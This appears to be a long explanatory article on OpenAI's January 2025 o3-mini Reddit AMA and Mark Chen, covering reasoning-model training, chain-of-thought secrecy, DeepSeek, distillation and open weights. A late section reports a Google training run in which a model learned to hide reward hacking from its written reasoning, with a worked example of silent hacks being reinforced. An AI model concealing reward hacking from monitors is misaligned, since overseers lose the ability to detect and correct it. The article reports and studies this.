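# Mark Chen and OpenAI's o3-mini Reddit AMA of January 2025

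## Mark Chen and OpenAI's reasoning models before the session

On 31 January 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a language model called o3-mini. The same day, six people from the company spent an hour answering the public's questions in a Reddit AMA ("Ask me anything"). They were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Mark Chen, a research leader; Kevin Weil, the chief product officer; Srinivas Narayanan, a vice president of engineering; and two researchers, Michelle Pokrass and Hongyu Ren. In its release post, OpenAI (2025) credits Chen, Altman and Weil under leadership, Narayanan under engineering, and Pokrass and Ren under training. This account of the AMA relies on published reports, not on the thread itself.

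o3-mini is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had been selling such models for less than five months, and a Chinese competitor had given one away eleven days earlier.

### Chen's position

Chen came to AI after a career in finance. In the notes to a podcast interview, the chip designer Arm credits Chen with leading the teams that created the image generator DALL-E, the code-writing model Codex, and GPT-4's ability to read images.

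Chen took a top research job at OpenAI after a run of departures. On 25 September 2024 the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, announced that she was leaving, and Altman then disclosed that the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a vice president of research, Barret Zoph, were leaving too. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) names Altman's replacements as Chen, who became senior vice president of research, and Jakub Pachocki, as chief scientist. Altman wrote in a note, reprinted in Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*, that the two would run the research organisation together.

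It is less clear when Chen became chief research officer. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO's role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025) describes OpenAI "elevating two executives to the C-suite", including Chen, in late March 2025. But Kantrowitz (2025) had already used the title on 27 February, in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had used it in January, in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*. OpenAI's announcement, *Leadership updates* (2025), describes Chen stepping into "an expanded role as Chief Research Officer", with the added task of tying research more closely to products. Fortune's *What an expanded mandate means for OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap* (2025) also describes his remit as expanding, but treats the change as a promotion. Probably Chen held the title by the day of the AMA and the March announcement enlarged the job, though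 the January evidence is a single blogger's label.

### How a reasoning model learns

Every large language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. A reasoning model is then trained further with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat attempts that earned a reward. In a 2024 talk called *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, Ren and two colleagues said that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, learned through this training to break problems into smaller steps and correct its own errors.

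OpenAI published little about the algorithm, but DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the R1 model in January 2025, published much more. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization. The core of that method is simple enough to do by hand.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model receives a maths problem whose answer the trainers know and writes eight separate attempts at it. Each attempt has a chain of thought (the text the model writes while working) and a final answer. A program compares the eight final answers with the known one and finds two right and six wrong. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting the average leaves each right attempt with +0.75 and each wrong attempt with −0.25. The usual method then divides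 these values by the standard deviation of the rewards, here about 0.43, which gives roughly +1.73 and −0.58.

Training uses those last two numbers to adjust the model's parameters. The adjustment is meant to raise the sum of *A* × log *p* over the eight attempts, where *p* is the probability the model gives to writing that attempt and *A* is the attempt's relative score. This makes each piece of text in the two successful attempts slightly more probable and each piece in the six failures slightly less probable. The trainers then move on to the next problem.

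In this scheme, nobody shows the model how to reason. If the two successful attempts happened to check the arithmetic, checking becomes more common. If one of them also digressed for a paragraph before recovering, the update makes digressions more common too. Only repetition over many problems separates the useful habits from the accidental ones.

The method also needs a model that already succeeds now and then, because if all eight attempts fail, every relative score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This may explain why an old and fairly obvious idea began to work when it did. Mowshowitz collected two competing explanations that January. A commenter called Thebes suggested that people had posted so many chains of thought online that pretraining now taught models the format. Another commenter, Prithviraj, who had tried this kind of checkable reward on models from GPT-1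 and GPT-2 in 2019 to Qwen Math in 2024, answered that the pretrained models had improved while the reinforcement learning stayed the same. In both explanations, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning has to work with.

### Chen on hallucination, October 2024

Chen had already recommended reinforcement learning to a Reddit audience for a different problem, hallucination, which is the tendency of language models to state false things with confidence. Someone asked about it in an earlier AMA that Chen held with Altman, Weil and Narayanan on 31 October 2024, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT Search. PPC Land's *OpenAI partners with Bing to power new ChatGPT search* summarises that session.

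Chen called hallucination "a fundamentally hard problem" because models learn from text written by people, who sometimes confidently assert things they are not sure of. He offered two remedies. Models were getting better at citing sources, which ties their answers to something a reader can check, and reinforcement learning could reward a model for not hallucinating. The fullest quotation is in a Mashable article that survives as a repost, Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI's Sam Altman had an AMA on Reddit* (2024). NDTV's *Here's What OpenAI's Sam Altman Has To Say About New Innovations* (2024) gives the same explanation and remedies.

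The diagnosis fits pretraining well enough, since a model that imitates human text will pick up its tone of certainty along with its facts. The second remedy is harder than the maths example suggests, because a program can check a sum, but checking a claim about an obscure person takes a grader that has the correct answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing can only raise the score, so training will favour it. Rewarding a model for not hallucinating therefore requires scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer. None of the reports include an explanation from Chen of how OpenAI would do that.

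PPC Land incorrectly credits Chen with confirming that current hardware is sufficient for artificial general intelligence. NDTV and the Mashable article both attribute that answer to Altman.

### Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought

From o1 onward, OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from ChatGPT users and showed them a rewritten summary instead. Shortly after the January session, it began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning.

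When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it explained why it would not show users the model's raw chain of thought. It said that if the chain of thought was legible and faithful, the company could read how the model reached an answer and might one day catch it planning to manipulate a user. The model had to write freely for this to work, so OpenAI said it could not train the chain of thought to comply with company policy or to please users. It also did not want to show the public a chain of thought that lacked this training. OpenAI cited user experience and competitive advantage as well, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

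The first part of this is sound, and the eight attempts show why. As long as the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing pushes the model to make its working look good. If training also penalises alarming sentences in the working, the update will favour attempts without them, whether or not the model has stopped doing what they described.

This is a weaker argument for secrecy, because OpenAI could have shown users the raw text and still declined to train on it, though that would have led to some embarrassing screenshots. The commercial reason explains the choice better. A competitor that can read the chains of thought can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Mowshowitz reported that about 800,000 samples of good reasoning were enough to turn ordinary models into reasoning models, and that Alex Dimakis had beaten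 the preview version of o1 on a test with a model trained on only 17,000.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Feng's *World's top AI brains debate if DeepSeek's model is a game changer* describes its capabilities as comparable to those of OpenAI's closed models. Mowshowitz's *On DeepSeek's r1* rates it a notch below o1 but "dramatically cheaper".

R1 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run them. Its licence allowed commercial use and let people train new models on R1's outputs, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes. DeepSeek kept the training data private, but Fortune (2025) found that it had revealed far more about its training than OpenAI had about o1 and o3. That disclosure may have mattered more to researchers than the weights. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*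 notes that reasoning models had until then lacked a founding paper like GPT-2's for pretraining, and that outsiders had been working from "potentially misleading blog posts".

R1 also showed its chain of thought, and people liked it. The investor Garry Tan, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, thought that seeing the reasoning made users trust the product a lot more. Nabeel Qureshi, quoted in the same piece, said it let users spot the model going wrong early and rewrite the prompt. He also expected OpenAI to follow, because its case for secrecy had weakened. That seems right for the commercial part of the case, since hiding o1's chains of thought protected less than it had a month earlier, now that anyone could copy those of a free model with a permissive licence. R1 did not affect OpenAI's argument about not training on the chain of thought.

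Investors focused on cost. DeepSeek had said that V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.5 million to train, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The $5.5 million covered much less than the headlines suggested. Mowshowitz explained that it was the market price of the computing time for V3's training run. It left out the chip cluster DeepSeek had built, the staff, the data, and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

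### Chen's reply to DeepSeek

Chen responded within days. His comment, which Mowshowitz reprints at length, opens by congratulating DeepSeek on R1, which he called "an o1-level reasoning model". He said DeepSeek's paper showed that the company had independently found some of the core ideas OpenAI had used on the way to o1, but he did not specify which. Chen rated R1 more highly than Mowshowitz had. His comment also amounted to a partial confirmation, from someone in a position to know, that DeepSeek's published method resembled OpenAI's secret one.

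In the rest of the comment, Chen argued that the reaction had been "somewhat overblown", especially about cost. He wrote that a developer can reach a given capability more cheaply by choosing the best mix of pretraining and reasoning. Both stages can also use more compute (the processing power used to train and run models), and OpenAI planned to push hard on both. Chen added that as distillation matured, lowering costs and raising capabilities were becoming separate problems, so a company's ability to serve a model cheaply did not show that it could build a better one.

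OpenAI was raising and spending huge sums on compute, so its head of research had a strong reason to play down a cheap rival. But Mowshowitz had independently reached much the same view of the training cost. He was less convinced by the claim that cost and capability were becoming less closely linked. A reasoning model gives better answers when it writes for longer, so whoever can produce text more cheaply can afford better answers. He granted that paying for ten times as much thinking is different from making the model smarter.

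Chen probably posted the comment on X, where Altman had also been posting company news; Mowshowitz prints it among other people's social media posts without naming the site. It certainly did not come from the January AMA, although the panel did take questions about DeepSeek. Mowshowitz's piece appeared on the Wednesday after Nvidia's Monday fall, so it dates from 29 January, two days before the session. The mistaken attribution comes from *OpenAI Research Chief on AI Advances*, a machine-written summary from December 2025 that says Chen praised DeepSeek during the January AMA.

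### o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini two days later. The company had previewed it in December 2024, so the model itself was not a response to R1, but it was the first reasoning model that ChatGPT offered to free users.

Developers could set o3-mini to low, medium or high reasoning effort, with higher settings giving it more time to think but slowing its answers. OpenAI reported that on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, o3-mini roughly matched the older o1-mini at low effort and the full o1 at medium, the standard setting in ChatGPT. At high effort it beat both, scoring 83.6% according to OpenAI's written description of the chart. In the dispute between Chen and Mowshowitz, the gain from changing one setting fits Mowshowitz's point about cheap thinking. But OpenAI still had to train a small model that could use the extra time, which is closer to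 Chen's point.

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, also reports less hallucination than in o1-mini. On PersonQA, a test of factual questions about people, o3-mini hallucinated 14.8% of the time, against 27.4% for o1-mini. The share of correct answers rose only from 19.6% to 21.7%, so the drop in hallucination may have come largely from declining to answer, roughly as one would expect if training rewarded a model for not making things up. But o1-mini had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI does not explain the drop, so it is weak evidence for the remedy Chen had proposed in October.

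OpenAI then graded its models for catastrophic risk in four areas, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. The system card also reports that o3-mini was the first to reach Medium for model autonomy, because it had improved at coding and research engineering. It solved 61% of a set of real software repair tasks with OpenAI's internal tools and 39% with publicly available ones. It did not reach High because it still did poorly on tests of real machine learning research, which a model would need to do to improve itself. Medium was the highest grade at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release, and the company cautioned that its tests set only a lower bound on what the model could do.

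## What was said in the session, and by whom

OpenAI's six-person panel took questions from 2pm to 3pm Pacific time on Friday 31 January 2025. A notice on the company's forum, *Reddit AMA with OpenAI's Sam Altman, Mark Chen, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan*, listed the topics as o3-mini, "the future of AI" and anything else within reason. Reddit users posted about 2,000 comments, according to VICE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They've 'Been on the Wrong Side of History'* (2025).

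The published reports quote no answers by Chen. Two of the longer ones, Windows Central's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has been on "the wrong side of history"* (2025) and VIVE's *OpenAI AMA* (2025), list Chen as a participant but give only his colleagues' answers.

Chen may still have written some of the answers. Reporters focused mostly on Altman, and Mowshowitz's *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA* lists many of the smaller answers without naming who gave them. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* quotes an unnamed representative replying "Nope" to a question about raising the price of ChatGPT Plus. That was probably Weil, whom Windows Central names as answering the question alongside Altman.

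### Products and the national laboratories

Mowshowitz wrote that most of the questions came down to "when do we get all the cool toys?" The main product answers are below, with the speaker's name where a report gives it.

| Topic | Who answered | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New image generator | Weil | In development, perhaps a couple of months away | Windows Central |
| New voice models | Altman | In development | VIVE |
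| Robots | Altman and Weil | Still working towards a truly capable one | VIVE |
| GPT-4o | Ren | More improvements to come | Windows Central |
| o3-mini's lack of knowledge after October 2023 | Altman and Ren | Web search makes it matter less; OpenAI is working on an update | Thurrott |
| Price of ChatGPT Plus | Altman and Weil | No increase; Altman would like to lower it over time | Windows Central |
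| File attachments and memory for reasoning models | Not named | In the works | Mowshowitz |
| Longer inputs | Not named | In the works, nothing to announce | Mowshowitz |

One user objected to OpenAI's new partnership with the US national laboratories, which included nuclear work, and worried that one small hallucination could kill everyone. Weil replied that the laboratories' scientists understood the limits of the models and checked their results by experiment. He did not think there was any chance they would "just yolo some model output into a nuclear calculation". His assurance depended on the people using the model, whereas Chen had talked in October about making models hallucinate less.

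### Chains of thought and distillation

Another user asked whether OpenAI would let people see all of a model's thinking tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and the thinking tokens together make up the chain of thought. Altman said yes, OpenAI would soon show "a much more helpful and detailed version", and added "credit to r1 for updating us". A more detailed version would still not be the raw text the user wanted. In VIVE's paraphrase, Weil said OpenAI was holding back because revealing a model's entire thought process could make it easier for competitors to replicate.

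The copying Weil had in mind is distillation, which is simple to do. A competitor collects several thousand problems with known answers, sends them to the stronger model, and saves each chain of thought and final answer. It discards the records with wrong final answers and trains its own model, the student, on the rest, in the same way as in pretraining. Given the problem, the student predicts each token of the saved text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the student's parameters to raise the sum of log *p* over all those tokens, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the saved token.

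Distillation gives the student much more to learn from than reinforcement learning does. Each of the eight attempts in the earlier example earned a single score, whereas in distillation the student gets a correction at every token, even on problems it could not have solved alone. If a saved chain of thought has 5,000 tokens and the answer has 3, a competitor who can see only the answer has 3 tokens per problem to learn from, and none of them shows how to reach the answer.

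It is also cheap. The 17,000 samples that Dimakis used would contain 85 million tokens, assuming 5,000 tokens each. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives o3-mini's price as $4.40 per million output tokens, so the set would cost $374 if OpenAI sold the raw text at that price. Copying everything a leading model can do would take far more tokens. In *What I learned this week*, Dwarkesh guessed in 2026 that it would take a trillion, but said he had no idea whether that was right. A trillion tokens would have cost $25 million at the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is still small next to the budget of a large AI company.

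So price does very little to protect OpenAI from this kind of copying. Its terms of service forbid it, though Mowshowitz joked that people kept breaking them. Hiding the raw text works better, because a model trained on rewritten summaries gets the main steps without most of the reasoning between them. More detailed summaries reveal more, which is presumably why Altman promised a better summary and not the full text.

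R1 is a problem for this argument, because secrecy did not stop DeepSeek from producing a model comparable to o1 about four months after o1's first release. ChatGPT users had never seen o1's raw chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not have collected it through ordinary use. Secrecy may still slow down less capable imitators.

Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for users to diagnose mistakes. The reviewer at TechTalks found o1 slightly better than R1 at handling messy data from the web, but preferred R1 for real applications because its mistakes were easier to trace. In one failed experiment, R1's chain of thought showed that the fault was in the separate component that fetched the data. o1 gave a wrong answer and a vague account of its reasoning, so the reviewer couldn't tell what to fix.

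Pachocki, who heads research with Chen, has since given a different reason for the secrecy. According to notes by Chiang, he denied that it was commercial gatekeeping and argued that if a company shows users the raw text, it will inevitably end up training against it, and the model will learn to hide thoughts that people dislike. OpenAI could have published the text without training on it, but Pachocki seems to think that such restraint would not last. That is plausible, since users would complain about what they saw and a company wants to please its users. His explanation is hard to reconcile with Weil's, which was about competitors, though both reasons were probably real.

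### Open weights

A user called lolzinventor asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research, and Altman's answer made the headlines. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"* (Sherrer, 2025) reprints the replies. Altman said OpenAI was discussing it. "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here", he wrote, and he thought the company needed a different open source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was "not our current highest priority". He did not name the colleagues who disagreed, and no report places Chen on either side.

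Weil was more careful, saying that OpenAI had released models before and was considering releasing more, but had made no final decisions. When someone else asked about releasing models that were no longer state of the art, Weil replied that the company would "definitely think about doing more of this".

lolzinventor had asked for two separate things. With the weights, anyone can run a model and modify it. With the research, a competitor can learn how to build its own. OpenAI had once been fairly generous with both, and Pastor, in *Faced With the Rise of DeepSeek*, dates the change to GPT-3, when the company began to withhold technical details from competitors. Most of the coverage merged the two under "open source". Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, even explained the term as publishing a program's source code, which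 the user had not asked for.

Mowshowitz thought Altman's answer was "catastrophically bad", mainly because of the phrase "wrong side of history". Telling people they are on the wrong side of history warns them that their opponents will win and will remember who resisted. If enough people believe the warning, they switch sides and make it come true, without anyone having to show that the winning side is right.

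Mowshowitz also thought it foolish for Altman to say this about something OpenAI would have to keep doing. He believed the company could not release its leading models because doing so would risk human extinction, destroy its business and harm national security, and the US government would probably step in to prevent it. Critics could therefore quote Altman's remark against him for years, and he could never satisfy them. Mowshowitz did not object to Weil's answer, and agreed that releasing some past models would do good.

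He is persuasive about the wording, but on policy he may have been arguing against something Altman did not say, since the user asked about "some" weights and Altman never mentioned the leading models. A company could release an older or smaller model and call that a different strategy. Mowshowitz expected that this compromise would not satisfy advocates of open models, and the early reactions suggest he was right. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source*, described the older models as "table scraps" and thought OpenAI was unlikely to release anything soon. Commenting on a blog post by Manton (2025), Anil Dash mocked Altman for playing both sides and wondered who could be in charge and able to make such a decision.

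Others took Altman more seriously. VentureBeat saw signs of a possible "seismic shift" in strategy. Thurrott's reviewer would normally have dismissed the remark as crisis public relations, but thought OpenAI was so chaotic that it could soon become a very different company.

The supporters of openness made several arguments, which do not all support the same policy. Chris Manning, an AI researcher quoted in AI News' *o3-mini launches, OpenAI on "wrong side of history"* (2025), complained that the best way to learn about language models was now to read papers by Chinese companies. He thought American laboratories were holding back American AI by keeping their architectures and algorithms secret. OpenAI could address that complaint by publishing papers, without releasing any weights.

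Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta releases the weights of its Llama models, made a geopolitical argument. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that if everyone was going to use one open model, "we should want it to be an American model". On the commercial side, industry insiders told Fortune that spring that business customers wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models, and that OpenAI was finding it harder to justify a fully closed approach as its competitors caught up.

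Zuckerberg and Mowshowitz both appealed to the national interest but reached opposite conclusions. They differ over what happens if an American company holds back. If a Chinese company will release an equally good model anyway, holding back protects nobody and loses the users. By the end of January, that was roughly the situation for models at R1's level, but not for whatever better models OpenAI had, which were the ones Mowshowitz was worried about.

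### DeepSeek and compute

One user called DeepSeek "this week's elephant", said it had probably trained its model on the output of other language models, and asked how it changed OpenAI's plans. Altman called the model very good and wrote, "We will produce better models, but we will maintain less of a lead than ..."

Altman's answer was frank for a chief executive whose company was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars, but it did not address the question about plans or the remark about other models' output. OpenAI had spent that week complaining that DeepSeek had broken its terms of use, and VICE would have liked to hear how the complaint fitted with Altman's new enthusiasm for openness. The panel left quite a few questions about DeepSeek unanswered, though VICE conceded that almost every AMA leaves some questions unanswered.

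Weil explained why OpenAI still wanted so much compute. The company was a partner in Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres across the United States, and Elon Musk had claimed that the investors did not have the money. Weil said that everything OpenAI had seen showed that more compute produced better models. It was scaling up two things at once, pretraining and reinforcement learning, as Chen had also said in his comment on DeepSeek's paper that week. Serving hundreds of millions of users took compute as well, and so would agents, meaning products that carry out tasks for a user continuously. He called Stargate "our factory for turning power/GPUs into awesome stuff for you". (GPUs are the chips that do most of this work.)

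Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute because the model has to write out every attempt before a program can score it. Eight attempts of 5,000 tokens each come to 40,000 tokens for one problem, and training covers many problems. A training run ends, but the cost of serving users keeps growing with every user and every extra minute of thinking. OpenAI had just added to that cost by giving free users a reasoning model.

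DeepSeek's $5.5 million did not cover two of the items on Weil's list, reinforcement learning and serving users. Weil explained why OpenAI would want more compute, but he gave no numbers, so his answer doesn't show that $500 billion was a sensible amount to spend on it.

### Fast takeoff and life after AGI

Altman expected to release the full o3 in "more than a few weeks, less than a few months". Mowshowitz took that to mean about a month and hoped OpenAI would still take the time for proper safety work, since he expected o3 to raise harder questions than o3-mini. Altman gave no date for GPT-5.

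Asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, Altman wrote that he found a fast takeoff "more plausible than i thought a couple of years ago" and that it was "probably time to write something about this". In *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*, McKay called this a notable shift from Altman's earlier, more measured position. VIVE suggested that OpenAI's internal research might point to exponential improvement. Altman's reply does not support that, because he gave no reason for changing his mind and "more plausible" could still mean unlikely.

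Mowshowitz noted that o3-mini, the model OpenAI released that day, scored 93% on coding questions from OpenAI's interview for research engineers but failed completely on a test based on code changes that OpenAI's own staff had made. The older GPT-4o managed some of those changes, so part of the failure may have come from how the test was set up. Even so, the results are mixed evidence at best, and a model that can't do its developers' coding work is still some way from building its successor.

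Another user asked the panel to imagine that it was 2030 and OpenAI had built a system that most people would call AGI (artificial general intelligence) and that beat the company's best engineers and researchers in speed and performance. The user asked whether there was a plan beyond "offer it on the website". Altman replied that the most important impact would be faster scientific discovery, which he believed contributed most to quality of life. Narayanan described AI that would work in the background on people's goals and check in with them when useful, and robots that could do useful tasks in the real world.

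Mowshowitz objected that Altman's two answers were inconsistent. The system the user asked about is better at research than OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI's research includes how to build AI. Such a system could speed up work on its own successor, which is how a fast takeoff would begin. Anyone who finds that plausible should expect consequences much larger than faster science, and Mowshowitz thought Altman's framing would mislead people. He considered Narayanan's picture plausible for some levels of capability, but not for the system in the question.

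The objection seems right, even though these were short replies typed in a busy hour. The user had asked for a plan, but Altman named a benefit and Narayanan described a product.

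## What OpenAI did next and what Chen said later

On 6 February 2025, within a week of the session, OpenAI kept the smallest of the promises it made there by giving free and paying users a longer summary of o3-mini's reasoning.

### The longer reasoning summary

*OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) reports an OpenAI representative's description of the new display. The model still wrote its full chain of thought, and users still could not see it. A second step then simplified anything overcomplicated, removed reasoning that OpenAI considered unsafe, and translated the rest into the user's language before it was displayed.

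This is good enough for finding ordinary mistakes. The reviewer at TechTalks gave o3-mini a messy file of stock prices and asked it to value a portfolio that put $140 a month into the "Magnificent 7", seven large American technology stocks. The longer summary showed which stocks the model picked, which it ignored, and how it split the money, so the reviewer could easily have spotted a mistake such as an eighth company in the portfolio.

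But a summary is new text that users cannot check against the original. If the model tries two methods, abandons both, and settles on an answer that only looks plausible, the simplifying step could turn this into one tidy derivation, and the user would then trust the answer too much. The safety filter is a bigger problem for anyone trying to detect a model's bad intentions, because it deletes the passages they would most want to read.

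The representative told Jackson that the raw text stayed hidden because it was hard to understand. That is a poor reason by itself, since R1's users had coped with raw text and OpenAI could have offered both versions. Weil's worry about competitors explains more of the decision. Jackson quotes him as saying in the AMA that power users wanted the full text and that OpenAI would "find the right way to balance it".

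Rewriting the reasoning does have one advantage for safety, because if users dislike what they read, OpenAI can adjust the rewriting without changing the model's own reasoning.

### o3 and ten times the reinforcement learning

OpenAI released the full o3 on 16 April 2025, just under eleven weeks after the AMA and within the range Altman had given. The release post (OpenAI, 2025) reported that the company had increased both the compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at answer time by about another factor of ten, and that performance was still clearly improving. OpenAI compared this with pretraining, where more compute had long produced better models.

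More compute can help by allowing more attempts at each problem than the eight in the earlier example. Suppose the model solves a hard problem once in fifty tries. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, so the model usually learns nothing from the problem. With eighty attempts, which take ten times the compute, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%, and the problem becomes useful for training. OpenAI could also have spent the extra compute on more problems or longer attempts, but its post does not show how the compute was divided.

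This supports the half of Weil and Chen's January claim that concerned reinforcement learning. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had disclosed how much compute it started from. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI had also trained o3, unlike o1, to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter.

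The release suggests that Chen and Mowshowitz were both more or less right in their disagreement about whether cheap thinking and better models are separate things. OpenAI reported that o3 beat o1 at equal cost and speed, so the improvement came from a better model and not just from more thinking. But o3 also kept improving when it had longer to think, as Mowshowitz would have expected.

### The gpt-oss models

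In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The numbers in the names are the models' approximate sizes in billions of parameters.

In a launch passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI claimed that the smaller model gave similar results to o3-mini on common benchmarks and needed only 16 GB of memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 20 billion parameters would fill 40 GB, so OpenAI stored most of them at about four bits each. People could run the model without paying OpenAI, and in October, less than nine months after the AMA, the company Nexa AI posted a video of the full model running on an Android phone.

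Mowshowitz had objected to releasing OpenAI's leading models, but OpenAI released less capable ones. This was closer to Weil's suggestion of releasing models that were no longer state of the art, although OpenAI built new models for the release. It was less useful to researchers such as Manning, who wanted OpenAI's methods.

The release also gave users access to the raw chain of thought, which the panel had declined to offer. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read every token it writes. Competitors can distil from that text too, but they can already download the model itself.

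### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

OpenAI had argued in 2024 that training a model's chain of thought to look good would make it less useful for monitoring. Two years later, Google tested this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly penalized the model's written reasoning for reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

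*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions.

If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving.

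For example, suppose a silent hack earns 1, an open hack, which the model mentions, earns 0.5, and an honest failure earns 0. If eight attempts produce one silent hack, two open hacks and five honest failures, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives the silent hack +0.75, each open hack +0.25 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes both kinds of hack more likely, but it reinforces the silent hack three times as strongly as each open one.

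In a comparable run where Google had hidden the model's thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger runs, but its direction matches OpenAI's prediction. Pachocki's worry about training against visible reasoning also becomes more plausible, since Google did so by accident.

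### How much of a lead was left

Altman had predicted in the AMA that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a related gap, between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a benchmark index, finds the first publicly available closed model that matched or beat it, and counts the days since that closed model's release.

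On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. On its release day, R1 had been 130 days behind OpenAI's preview of o1, which was released on 12 September 2024.

Those two figures are not quite comparable, because the count grows every day until a better open-weight model arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on the day Moonshot released its weights. By this measure, it was a closer competitor than the model that alarmed investors in January 2025.

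Three months is probably a low estimate of the gap. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones, and that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. The private results are harder to inflate, because developers can train on material that resembles a public test. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

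Altman's forecast that OpenAI would have a smaller lead was, if anything, too optimistic, because it is not clear that OpenAI had any lead among publicly available models by late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Raschka's comparison. In October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis had given Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53.

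### Chen on reasoning

Chen returned to several of the AMA's subjects in three later interviews. He and Pachocki spoke to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), published in September. Chen then appeared alone on two podcasts, Core Memory for *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) in December and Latent Space for *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) the following June.

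The published transcripts contain errors, so their wording may not be exact. The a16z transcript also puts some of Pachocki's answers under Chen's name and other answers under the interviewer's, so statements from that interview are attributed here to the pair.

On Core Memory, Chen described reasoning as a bet OpenAI had made more than two years earlier, when it was "very unpopular". Pretraining and the later training that turned a raw model into a product both worked, so few people saw why the company should invest in anything else. He told Latent Space that even OpenAI's staff had asked why it should. He credited Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, among others, with the conviction to go ahead.

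As Chen granted in January 2025, DeepSeek may have found the core ideas independently. But by then OpenAI had shown that a large investment in reasoning could be worthwhile, and that is valuable information even when the method is secret.

Chen also told Latent Space that reinforcement learning has the most trouble in fields where answers are hard to grade. He said two experts can disagree wildly about the same piece of creative writing, whereas in maths and computer science there is "cold hard truth". Researchers were working on ways around this, but he did not present the problem as solved.

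Chen and Pachocki had sounded more hopeful in the a16z interview. They argued that the distinction between checkable and open-ended problems fades as problems get longer. Someone trying to prove a famous conjecture also faces open-ended questions, such as which fields of mathematics might be relevant, whether physics offers any inspiration, and what programme of work to develop.

That is a good argument about the kind of thinking involved, but it doesn't remove the grading problem. A program can check a finished proof no matter how open-ended the search was, but nobody has an equivalent check for a novel.

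Chen had his own test for new models, which he described on Core Memory. The task is to produce a random number from 42 equally likely possibilities, using only generators that choose among a prime number of possibilities, each prime being below 42. The model must use as few calls to those generators as it can on average. Since 42 = 2 × 3 × 7, three calls are an obvious solution, but two are enough:

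1. Call the generator with 41 possibilities.
2. For 21 of its results, call the generator with 2 possibilities. For another 14, call the one with 3, and for the remaining 6, call the one with 7.
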